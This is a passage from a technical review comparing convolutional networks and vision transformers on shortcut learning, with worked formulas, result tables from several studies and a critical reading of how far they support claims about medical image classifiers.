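The vector $p_i$ lists the 768 colour values in the square (16 × 16 × 3), $E$ is a learned matrix that all squares share, and $e_i$ is a position encoding, a vector that represents the square's location. If the patch lines up with the grid, it fills nine of the 196 tokens. If it moves eight pixels right and eight down, it touches 16 tokens and fills only four. A ViT therefore also shares weights, but in steps of 16 pixels, and it has to learn that the two versions show the same object.

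In self-attention, each token yields a query $q_i = W_Q t_i$, a key $k_i = W_K t_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V t_i$. The softmax function turns the match between queries and keys into weights that sum to one, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The layer adds $o_i$ to the token and processes the result further. The original ViT also has a class token, which belongs to no square, and the final vector of this token goes to the classification layer.

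How much of the class token's attention can the patch take? If all image tokens match equally well, the nine patch tokens receive 9/196 of the weight, or 4.6% (ignoring the attention that the class token pays to itself). If each patch token's match score is higher than the others by $g$, their share becomes

$$\frac{9e^{g}}{9e^{g} + 187}$$

This is 26% for $g = 2$, 49% for $g = 3$ and 88% for $g = 5$. Average pooling gives the four patch cells 8% of the weight whatever they contain, whereas softmax weights depend on content, and any weight the patch gains reduces the mole's share. This is the best mechanistic reason to expect a ViT to rely more on local artifacts.

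This is not a strong reason, though. Each attention layer has several parallel heads with their own weights, so one head can attend to stamped text or a patch while the others attend to the lesion. The class token also retains information from earlier layers. The same formula can also suppress the patch, whose share is only 0.2% at $g = -3$. Training determines whether attention amplifies or suppresses the patch, just as it determines the size of $w_k$ in a CNN.

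Self-attention connects distant parts of the image from the first layer, which is another often cited reason for a difference. These connections help with a rule that combines two regions, such as "a ruler suggests melanoma only beside a large mole". The simple shortcut "patch, therefore benign" doesn't require them, because a CNN can detect the patch in one corner and pass the result to the output through average pooling, without using the mole.

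### Predictions for each form of artifact

The formulas for convolution and self-attention don't settle which would respond more strongly to a local artifact. Convolutional filters are well suited to detecting a small object with sharp edges, and softmax can concentrate attention on the object's tokens. The amount of training data may matter more than either mechanism. Locality builds into a CNN the useful assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, whereas a ViT has to learn this from data. With few training images, a ViT may therefore learn the signs of disease poorly and rely mostly on the artifact.

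In *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images*, Kim and Ryu (2024) compared two CNNs, ResNet50 and DenseNet201, with two transformers of broadly similar size, DeiT-Small and Swin-Tiny. When they covered 15 to 60% of the lesion in chest X-rays, the transformers lost less performance than the CNNs. They attribute this to convolution's dependence on neighbouring pixels. But a network that diagnoses from a drain or a text marker would also lose little performance with the lesion covered, so the transformers could be relying on artifacts either more or less than the CNNs.

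An image-wide artifact, such as scanner noise, reaches every cell of a CNN's feature map and every transformer token, so pooling doesn't dilute it and attention has no advantage in focusing on a few tokens. Any difference between the networks should come from which patterns they detect most easily. If CNNs prefer texture, meaning fine repeated detail, they should rely more on noise and smoothing than transformers do. A colour cast is different because either kind of network can compute a region's average colour in a single linear step.

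Oh and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, including blur, compression and changes in brightness, to CheXpert X-rays. The AUC fell by an average of 0.077 for the CNNs and 0.067 for the transformers. At the two mildest levels, which they consider typical of real images, the families differed by only 0.002. ResNet50 lost the most, 0.09, while DenseNet201 and Swin-Tiny each lost 0.07. The corruption had no link to the diagnosis, so the test measured tolerance of unfamiliar images. A network that tolerates noise well could still use it as a shortcut if the noise were correlated with the disease.

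The clearest prediction is for geometric artifacts, where position is the cue. When an object moves, a convolution's response moves with it, and average pooling then discards most of the location. Some location information remains because the network pads the image's edges with zeros and reduces its resolution in coarse steps. A ViT receives the location directly in $e_i$. Without position encodings, shuffling the squares wouldn't change the class token's output, because attention sums over the squares and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A positional shortcut should therefore be easiest to learn for a ViT with position encodings, harder for a CNN with average pooling, and hardest for a ViT without position encodings.

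Another test in the same study partly supports this. Oh and colleagues shifted each X-ray in two random ways and counted how often the network gave both versions the same label. The two CNNs each did so 89% of the time and DeiT-Small 84%, but Swin-Tiny reached 90%. Swin also has position information, but it progressively merges neighbouring tokens, much as a CNN reduces its resolution, and averages the final tokens. Sensitivity to position seems to depend on these design choices as well as on attention.

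### Planted shortcuts in small networks

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested a positional shortcut by inserting a 4×4-pixel white square into images from four small public datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects), at a different location for each class. They trained a CNN, a ViT and a plain fully connected network on these images, then compared each network's accuracy on test images with and without the square. All the networks scored almost perfectly with the square and much worse without it. The drop was largest for ViTs and smallest for CNNs on all four datasets.

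In a shorter follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added ViTs without position encodings and a second kind of shortcut based on pixel intensity. Their abstract and results are contradictory on position encodings. In the abstract, they write that ViTs, "particularly those without positional encodings", almost entirely ignored the real features when a shortcut was present. In the results, they report that ViTs with position encodings relied most on the positional shortcut, while those without them came much closer to the CNNs.

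The attention formula is more consistent with the second statement. A ViT without position encodings should struggle to use a white square whose location alone indicates the class, although the square may still reveal something about its location by crossing token boundaries differently in different places. The abstract could be right about the intensity shortcut, but the follow-up gives no separate results for it. It would be unwise to cite this work as evidence that removing position encodings makes a ViT more prone to shortcuts.

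Suhail and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. High rates produced larger accuracy differences, and CNNs trained at low rates were the most resistant to adopting the shortcut completely. They suggest that models trained at high rates learn whatever is easiest. This complicates the comparison between CNNs and transformers, since one rate may not suit both. Longer training on the altered images also increased reliance on the shortcut in the earlier study.

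The CNNs' advantage is expected for a cue defined by its location, given their weight sharing and pooling. But most medical artifacts, such as rulers and drains, are informative because they are present, wherever they appear in the image. The results are therefore more relevant to side markers or patient position than to a coloured patch that could appear anywhere.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used a cue that spreads over the object. The first task had four shapes and four textures, and the correct label was the shape. During training, each shape usually had the same texture, but in the conflict test it had a texture associated with a different shape. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25 on this test.

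| Network and training order | Accuracy when texture matches | Conflict accuracy | Share of conflict images labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, ordinary training | 0.894 | 0.056 | 0.879 |
| Small CNN, random textures first | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.102 |
| Small ViT, ordinary training | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.937 |
| Small ViT, structural images first | – | 0.643 | 0.128 |

Both networks scored far below chance because they followed the texture. The changed training orders delayed this shortcut by starting either with images whose textures didn't predict the shape or with images that emphasised structure, for example through outlines. The CNN lost less than two points of ordinary accuracy and gained about 76 points of conflict accuracy. The figures of 0.812 and 0.643 come from different training orders, so we can't conclude from them that the CNN responded better to the reordering.

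In a second task with textured digits, Park and colleagues varied how reliably the texture predicted the digit in the first stage of training, then trained briefly on images where it was a strong cue. When the texture matched the digit in 25% of first-stage images, conflict accuracy was 0.633 for a tiny CNN and 0.954 for a tiny attention network. When it always matched, they scored 0.032 and 0.480. The attention network relied much less on the texture than the CNN did, whereas the two had failed almost equally in the first task.

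The same researchers describe the reliability of a cue by the information it carries about the label. Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes and the texture matches the label with probability $p$. The information $I$ is the uncertainty about the label without the texture, minus what remains once the texture is known. Part of what remains, $H(p)$, is doubt about whether the two match:

$$I = \log_2 K - \big[H(p) + (1-p)\log_2(K-1)\big], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

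With ten classes, $I$ is zero at $p = 0.1$, about 1.7 bits at $p = 0.75$ and 3.3 bits at $p = 1$. Park and colleagues found that blurring or otherwise degrading the images didn't help if the texture still predicted the label perfectly, so the amount of information in the cue mattered more than image quality.

A small CNN and a ResNet18, trained on photographs with textures laid over them, did not keep the benefit of starting with unbiased images. After initial training with an uninformative texture, average conflict accuracy was 0.305. One pass through images where the texture was highly predictive reduced it to 0.047, and 48 passes reduced it to zero. A medical network that begins with balanced images and then continues on a hospital's own biased ones could lose its protection in the same way.

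Experiments like these can show that both designs can learn a shortcut, and they can isolate the effect of one change within a single network, because the researchers know exactly where the cue is and how often it matches the label. They are a poor basis for ranking the two families, because shallow networks and tiny images leave little room for convolution and attention to differ in range, and a small ViT trained from scratch lacks the data this design usually needs. Park and colleagues treat the trend within each model as the robust finding and caution against a general ranking of architectures.

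### Which layers encode the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained larger networks from scratch and from ImageNet weights. They blended a handwritten digit into the upper left corner of small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. In the biased version, they forced the digit to match the class in 127 of every 128 images. In the clean version, the digits were random. Testing on clean images works almost like a conflict test, because the digit usually points to the wrong class.

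The table shows how much training on biased images instead of clean ones raised each network's error on clean images, in percentage points. All these networks used the AdamW optimiser.

| Network | Faint digit, fine-tuned | Strong digit, fine-tuned | Faint digit, from scratch | Strong digit, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 4.6 | 14.1 | 6.8 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 7.2 | 21.0 | 28.4 | 41.4 |
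| VGG-11 (older CNN) | 22.3 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 50.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer CNN) | 3.6 | 9.7 | – | – |

Among the fine-tuned networks, the transformer did better than the two older CNNs and worse than ConvNeXt. Convolution alone can't explain a range from 9.7 to 45.2 points. Model size may explain part of that range, since ConvNeXt-T has about five times as many parameters as DeiT-Ti.

Training from scratch changes the order, but only for the strong digit. DeiT-Ti's total error was then 63.3%, against 48.4% for ResNet-18. Much of that gap existed without the shortcut, since DeiT-Ti had an error of 18.7% and ResNet-18 had 7.0% when trained on clean images. The digit raised the error by a similar amount in both. With SGD as the optimiser, the rise was smaller in the transformer (31.7 points against 42.0). A higher error without the shortcut may also have inflated the ViTs' accuracy difference in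 the white-square experiments, but Suhail and Sethi report no networks trained without the square, so this can't be checked.

The transformer's advantage after fine-tuning also depended on the cue, so a result for a mark in the corner doesn't carry over to a cue that fills the background. When the background of a bird photograph was the shortcut, error rose by 17.9 points in DeiT-Ti and 16.1 in ResNet-18. On photographs of faces, where gender predicted hair colour, error rose by 13.5 to 15.3 points in all four networks.

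To find where the shortcut arises, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six consecutive blocks and trained two copies together. In one kind of experiment, the early blocks learned only from clean images, while the later blocks of one copy learned from biased ones. If this removes most of the extra error, the early blocks must normally do much of the encoding of the shortcut, which means making the cue easy for later blocks to use. The next table sums the contributions reported for each block to show how much of the extra error disappeared when the first three blocks learned from clean images.

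| Network | Strong digit, fine-tuned | Strong digit, from scratch | Faces, fine-tuned | Faces, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 67% | 16% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 18% | 7% | 11% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | – | 5% | – |

In every column, the transformer encoded more of the shortcut early than any CNN did. This fits the formulas, since attention can carry information about the digit across the whole image in its first layers, while a CNN needs depth to assemble lines into a recognisable digit. However, "early" means something different in each, because the CNNs were divided where the resolution falls, while the middle of DeiT was divided into four equal parts.

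Tsoy and Konstantinov report that, for the digits and the faces, training from scratch instead of fine-tuning tended to make the transformer encode the cue earlier and the CNNs encode it later. Their figures support this only in part. The share in DeiT-Ti's first block, which turns squares into tokens, rose from 1% to 24% for the strong digit and from 2% to 20% for the faces. With a faint digit it was 75%. But the share in its first three blocks fell for the strong digit, as the table shows. The CNNs did shift later for the digit, and the share in VGG-11's fifth block rose from 9% to 52%, but ResNet-18 hardly changed on the faces. Contrary to the trend, the CNNs encoded bird backgrounds earlier when trained from scratch.

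The type of cue explained 46% of the variation in where fine-tuned networks encoded the shortcut, while the architecture explained 26%. Boland and colleagues had found that CNNs encode local cues later than cues spread through the image. The CNNs trained from scratch here showed the same pattern, encoding the digit later than the background, but the fine-tuned DeiT-Ti encoded the digit earlier than the background.

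The families were more alike in how they lost the real features. When the final classification layer was trained on clean images and all earlier layers on biased ones, about 20% of the extra error from the strong digit remained in DeiT-Ti and 24% in ResNet-18. Most of the information about the object had therefore survived in both backbones, but the final layer had not used it. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025), an earlier workshop study of CNNs alone, also identified forgetting of the real features as a key reason for the fall in accuracy.

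### Texture preference, and whether it is a fault

The belief that CNNs rely more on texture than shape comes largely from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. CNNs trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. If this texture bias is real and general, CNNs should be especially prone to shortcuts such as grain, smoothing or dense hair.

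Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test forces a choice between two cues and biases that choice towards texture. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it kept some of the colours and contours of the object it came from. Human participants chose their answers from icons that showed silhouettes. A network may also prefer one cue when two conflict without depending on it in ordinary images.

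Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away the texture left an ordinary ResNet50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left 83%. A six-by-six grid, which also breaks up small parts such as an eye or a wheel, left only 28%, compared with 76% for people. With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet50 design kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. They conclude that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training or newer designs, including ViTs, reduce this dependence substantially.

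This changes the prediction for medical artifacts, because a network that depends on local shape should easily learn to use rulers, drains and printed letters, which have a distinctive form within a small area. It should not be especially prone to relying on noise. The training recipe also seems to matter at least as much as the choice between convolution and attention, as the patch attacks by Bai and colleagues had suggested.

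*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether recent ViTs use an object's shape to separate it from its background, and most did, under several kinds of training. This doesn't rule out that they also use texture. It is also little evidence that ViTs ignore artifacts, since a coloured patch or a ruler has a clear shape of its own.

The direct medical comparison provides weaker evidence than its summary suggests. Oh and colleagues trained the networks on ISIC 2017, which has 2,000 training images of skin lesions in three classes, and tested them on altered versions. When they blanked out the inside of each lesion and left only its outline, the AUC fell by 0.196 for the CNNs and 0.186 for the transformers. It fell by 0.18 for both DenseNet201 and DeiT-Small. For melanoma, the AUC fell less for the CNNs (0.143) than for the transformers (0.198), the opposite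 of what we would expect if the CNNs relied more on texture.

The texture test used only the inside of the lesion, cropped and stretched to fill the frame. The AUC fell by 0.371 for the CNNs and 0.404 for the transformers, but the CNNs' smaller fall is due to ResNet50, and DenseNet201 lost more than either transformer. The results also include a fall of 1.11 for one hybrid network, which is impossible because AUC ranges from 0 to 1. Other falls of about 0.7 would leave the networks far worse than guessing. These figures can't support the conclusion that CNNs rely on texture and transformers on shape in skin images.

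Even if a preference for texture were proven, it wouldn't necessarily be a defect in dermatology. Doctors look for uneven colour, an irregular border and an irregular pigment network, which is a mesh of brown lines inside the lesion. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification* that skin datasets differ in which features they favour and that classification depends on complex combinations of features beyond shape. Some classifiers even improved when the researchers moved away from the usual aim of making networks favour shape. Burgert and colleagues also report that medical imaging models depend especially on colour, whereas models of ordinary photographs depend more on shape.

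Lucieri and colleagues could also recover individual features from the classifiers' internal representations even where the classifiers didn't use them. A classifier can therefore contain information about a lesion's border and still base its diagnosis on something else. For an artifact made of texture, such as hair across a mole, training has to reduce the artifact's influence while keeping that of the pigment network underneath. Training that discourages the use of texture in general would weaken both, and could remove evidence of melanoma.

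## How much of the difference comes from pre-training?

The ViTs that relied so heavily on planted white squares had no pre-training. Most medical classifiers are pre-trained, and pre-training can change which family relies more on a shortcut. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) tested this in the preprint *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, which Ghosal and Li (2023) expanded into a journal article of the same title. They concluded in the preprint that, given enough pre-training, ViTs resist spurious correlations better than CNNs. This is true of the networks they first compared, but later results, including some of their own, don't support it as a general rule.

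### The original comparison

Ghosal and colleagues used three datasets in which a cue predicts the label in most training images:

- Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water.
- CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise gray hair, and 3,208 of the 4,010 gray-haired people in the training images are men.
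- ColorMNIST, which has white handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. Two colours account for 90% of the zeros, and two others for 90% of the ones.

None of these cues is a small object beside the subject, as a ruler is beside a mole.

On each dataset, they used standard training to fine-tune three ViTs and three networks from BiT (Big Transfer), a family of ResNets designed for large-scale pre-training. All six were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million images by their count, compared with 1.3 million in ImageNet-1k. The table gives mean test accuracy over three runs, in percent.

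| Network | Parameters (millions) | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 97.4 | 94.1 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 96.3 | 91.5 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | 89.5 | 71.7 | 96.7 | 88.6 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 | 94.9 | 80.5 | 97.3 | 89.8 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5 | 94.1 | 77.5 | 97.2 | 89.3 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5 | 92.1 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 87.7 |

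On CelebA, the best ViT and the best BiT have almost the same average accuracy (97.4% and 97.3%), but the ViT has higher worst-group accuracy (94.1% versus 89.8%). It also has less than half as many parameters as the BiT. Model size still matters within each family, and the smallest ViT came last on Waterbirds.

Worst-group accuracy depends on both how well a network recognises birds and how much it relies on the background. To measure reliance on the background more directly, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both kinds of background and counted how often a correct answer stayed the same when only the background changed. ViT-B/16 was consistent for 93.9% of these images and BiT-M-R50x3 for 92.9%. This gap is one point, compared with 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy, so much of ViT-B/16's advantage may come from recognising birds better. The gap between the two networks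 with just over 20 million parameters was 4.4 points (93.3% against 88.9%), and ViT-Ti/16 was consistent for only 77.6%. The test includes birds that the networks had seen in training, because the 11,788 birds are the whole collection from which Waterbirds was built. This probably makes all the networks look more consistent than they are.

Another test used backgrounds with no bird. A network that relies on the background should be about as confident on these as on real bird photographs. Using the network's output to tell the two apart gave an AUC of 0.91 for ViT-B/16 and 0.59 for BiT-M-R50x3. In the CelebA version, which used photographs of bald men, the ViT's advantage almost disappeared (0.88 against 0.85).

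### Less pre-training data

In the preprint, Ghosal and colleagues also tested networks pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the ranking reversed. DeiT-B, which has the same layout as ViT-B, reached a worst-group accuracy of 44.6% on Waterbirds, while BiT-R50x3 reached 60.3%. The researchers suggested that when pre-training data are limited, attention picks up the spurious correlation through its connections between all parts of the image, whereas a CNN's built-in locality partly makes up for the missing data.

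The journal version weakens this explanation. It replaced DeiT with DeiT-III, a newer training recipe for the same kind of transformer, and DeiT-III-Base reached 69.6% with the same ImageNet-1k images. The 25-point difference between these two transformers of the same size is larger than the gap between DeiT-B and BiT that the explanation was meant to explain. The journal version concludes that both families have limited robustness when the pre-training set is small.

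It also added Swin and ConvNeXt. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent.

| Network | Family | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | transformer | 69.6 | 82.5 | 12.9 |
| Swin-Base | transformer | 61.7 | 87.5 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 66.1 | 76.7 | 10.6 |
| BiT-R50x3 | CNN | 60.3 | 80.5 | 20.2 |
| DeiT-III-Small | transformer | 65.1 | 76.2 | 11.1 |
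| Swin-Tiny | transformer | 50.7 | 78.5 | 27.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 63.2 | 69.6 | 6.4 |
| BiT-R50x1 | CNN | 63.5 | 75.1 | 11.6 |

Every network did better when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k than on the smaller ImageNet-1k. Swin and ConvNeXt are the closest comparison of architectures here, because each pair has nearly the same number of parameters and needs the same amount of computation. ConvNeXt-B was 4.4 points ahead of Swin-Base with ImageNet-1k but 10.8 points behind with ImageNet-21k. In the smaller pair, ConvNeXt went from 12.5 points ahead to 8.9 behind. Whether convolution or attention looks safer in this comparison therefore depends on the pre-training set. The smaller gaps are uncertain because no spread across runs is given.

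Ghosal and Li add that transformers benefit more than CNNs from the larger collection. They support this by comparing two models on CelebA, DeiT-III-Base, which gained 6.5 points of worst-group accuracy, and BiT-R50x3, which gained 1.5. But in their other CelebA results, the smallest BiT gained more than the smallest DeiT-III (4.6 points for BiT-R50x1 and 2.9 for DeiT-III-Small), and the middle-sized BiT gained slightly more than the middle-sized DeiT-III.

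Without pre-training, the three ViTs and three BiTs fitted the Waterbirds training images perfectly but had a worst-group accuracy near zero, so neither architecture by itself protected against the spurious correlation.

### What fine-tuning contributes

Ghosal and Li tested whether the ViTs' advantage came from their pre-trained features. They used linear probing, in which the backbone stays frozen and only a new classification layer is trained. On Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 and BiT-M-R50x3 then had the same worst-group accuracy, 68.3%. ViT-S/16 dropped to 35.9%, compared with 62.1% for BiT-M-R50x1. The smaller ViT was at a disadvantage in this test, because its classification layer received 384 numbers per image and the BiT's received 2,048. But these results show no sign that the ViTs' pre-trained features were better at separating bird from background, so their lead must have arisen during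 fine-tuning.

Ghosal and Li attribute the difference to ViTs generalising better from counterexamples, the few training images in which the cue points to the wrong label. They tested this by removing some of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Both ViT-S/16 and BiT-M-R50x1 got worse, but the BiT declined faster and was close to guessing with 90% of these images removed. This fits their explanation, but the explanation nearly restates the result, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is itself accuracy on counterexamples.

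Shrinking the whole training set instead gave less clear evidence. With a quarter of the images, DeiT-III-Small reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% and BiT-M-R50x1 reached 63.1%. With a tenth of the images (480, including five waterbirds on land), they reached 54.9% and 49.3%. Both families did badly with so few counterexamples, and many medical datasets are just as short of them.

They also found that in ViT-B/16, tokens all over the image attended most to the beak, claws and feathers, even with a misleading background, while ViT-Ti/16 attended to the background in such cases. They also report that restricting attention to nearby tokens made a ViT much less robust. But attention across the whole image can't be a general requirement for robustness, because Swin also restricts attention to local windows and Swin-Base had one of the highest scores in the study.

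The models in the main comparison were pre-trained on the same images but fine-tuned differently. The ViTs used a learning rate ten times higher than the BiTs and received images enlarged to 384 by 384 pixels. The augmentation experiments show how much such choices can matter. They start from DeiT-III-Small and BiT-M-R50x1, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and change one augmentation at a time.

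| Augmentation in fine-tuning | DeiT-III-Small, worst group (%) | BiT-M-R50x1, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| RandAugment (random distortions) | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| Mixup (blends two images) | 79.6 | 62.8 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 77.6 | 40.8 |

The gap between the transformer and the CNN is 1 point with the default settings and 37 points with CutMix. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, CutMix helped a ResNet-50 withstand adversarial patches, so an augmentation that protects a CNN from one problem can make it more vulnerable to another.

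The choice of transformer matters too. ViT-S/16 and DeiT-III-Small have the same number of parameters and were both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, yet their worst-group accuracies were 85.5% and 76.2%. The convolutional BiT-M-R50x1 reached 75.1%, so comparing it with ViT-S/16 suggests a large advantage for transformers, while comparing it with DeiT-III-Small suggests almost none.

### Evidence from more networks

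In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested far more networks, using spurious cues that occur naturally in ImageNet. For example, many of its hummingbird photographs include a bird feeder, and classifiers label a photograph of a feeder alone as a hummingbird. They chose 100 such pairs of cue and class, and for each pair collected 75 photographs that show the cue without the object.

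Their score asks whether the network gives a higher probability to real examples of a class than to images of the cue. For class $k$, with $p_k$ the predicted probability of that class,

$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x_{\text{object}}) > p_k(x_{\text{cue}})\big)$$

where $x_{\text{object}}$ is a random test photograph of the class and $x_{\text{cue}}$ a random photograph of the cue alone. The final score is the average over the 100 classes. A network that ignores the cues should score 1.

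| Network | Family | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on 1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | CNN | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

More pre-training data generally helped both CNNs and transformers, but fine-tuning on the smaller set removed part of the benefit. However, a small DeiT-III gained nothing from the larger collection (0.851 without it, 0.845 with it). Swin-B also departed from the pattern, scoring higher after fine-tuning (0.877) than before (0.808), although Neuhaus and colleagues list Swin among the networks that got worse. They conclude that transformers offer no strong advantage over CNNs.

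The photographs may be biased against CNNs, because each was included only if at least two of four classifiers, all CNNs, misclassified it. The CNNs with large pre-training sets still matched the transformers. One of the four classifiers was ConvNeXt-B, a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L, so the selection may also have lowered ConvNeXt-L's score without large pre-training and exaggerated its gain from ImageNet-21k.

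Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that pre-training on ImageNet-21k helps because the dataset has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, so a network learns to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. The amount of data seems to matter less. Networks pre-trained with CLIP, which matches images to their captions, were trained on about two billion captioned images but did no better than those pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. A network can also score well and still rely on a shortcut. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 on the class "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as quills.

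### Training method within one architecture

The effect of pre-training is easier to isolate when the architecture stays fixed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of ViT-B/16 that differ in training. The first was trained with labels. The second used DINO, which trains one copy of the network to match another copy's output without labels. The third used MAE, which trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

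Their measure uses the fact that a ViT can process an image with some tokens missing. It has four steps:

1. Give the network the whole image, with its 196 tokens, and record its confidence $\hat y$ in the correct class.
2. Remove token $k$, run the network again to get $\hat y_{-k}$, and calculate the token's influence, $\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$. Repeat this for every token.
3. Use a box drawn by a human around the object to divide the tokens into those inside, $B_{\text{in}}$, and those outside, $B_{\text{out}}$.
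4. Compare the influence of the two sets, by average (A-TSI) or by maximum (M-TSI):

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k \in B_{\text{out}}} \Delta_k}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{k \in B_{\text{in}}} \Delta_k}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in B_{\text{out}}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in B_{\text{in}}} \Delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means the area outside the object had more influence than the object. In an invented skin image, a mole fills 36 tokens and a coloured patch fills nine of the other 160. Suppose the mole's tokens have an average influence of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.20, the patch's tokens have an average of 0.10 and a maximum of 0.30, and the rest have none. M-TSI is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, which flags the patch. A-TSI is only 0.11, because the 151 tokens with no influence lower the average outside the mole. Kang and colleagues also prefer M-TSI, and it detected watermarks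 in ImageNet photographs.

Removing a token avoids the black rectangle left by masking, which can itself mislead a network. But removing one token at a time can underestimate the effect of a large artifact. Removing one of the patch's nine tokens leaves eight that still show it, so the output may barely change.

On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The average A-TSI was 0.54, 0.33 and 0.61. Since all three networks had the same architecture, the differences must come from the training. The differences were smaller on the 12,458 photographs that at least one network got wrong, where the average M-TSI was 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. M-TSI varied widely between photographs, with standard deviations at least as large as the averages.

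Influence from outside the box is only a proxy for reliance on spurious cues, because a box may miss part of the object and some context is legitimate evidence. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the scores against known spurious correlations. A standard CNN can't drop part of its input in this way, so the measure can compare training methods for ViTs but can't rank ViTs against CNNs.

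For their medical case, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three pre-trained ViTs to classify invasive breast masses in VinDr-Mammo, a public set of mammograms. They treated the whole breast, rather than the mass, as the inside region. The influential tokens lay in breast tissue in the example images with low scores, while images with high scores had some outside the breast, for instance in fatty tissue of the chest. The paper gives examples but no averages, so the case can't show how often this happens or which kind of pre-training reduces it. Because the whole breast counts as inside, a misleading mark there would also count as legitimate evidence.

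### Does this carry over to medical images?

Pre-training clearly helps transformers diagnose from medical images. *Pretrained ViTs Yield Versatile Representations For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2023) compared CNNs and transformers on five medical datasets. On the skin images of ISIC 2019, ResNet50 had a higher recall than DeiT-S without pre-training (0.660 vs. 0.579), but DeiT-S had the higher recall when both were pre-trained on ImageNet (0.844 vs. 0.810). On CheXpert, pre-training reduced the CNN's lead in AUC from 0.034 to 0.007, and additional DINO training on the X-rays removed it.

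This comparison of architectures is fairly well controlled, because the two networks are similar in size and the team searched for the best learning rate separately for each family, although it had tuned the other settings for CNNs. But the team measured performance only on ordinary test images. Those in ISIC 2019 include thousands with ruler marks or a dark border, so better recall could come from recognizing either the lesions or these marks more accurately.

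*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) added medical pre-training and tests on X-rays from other hospitals. Krones fine-tuned ResNet50 and a small ViT on the NIH chest X-rays, with five random seeds each, and tested them on collections from Vietnam, Spain and California. The table shows the average AUC for five findings.

| Network and pre-training | NIH | VinDr-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
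|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.848 | 0.689 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.712 |
| ViT-small, none | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| ViT-small, ImageNet | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| ViT-small, ImageNet then chest X-rays | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |
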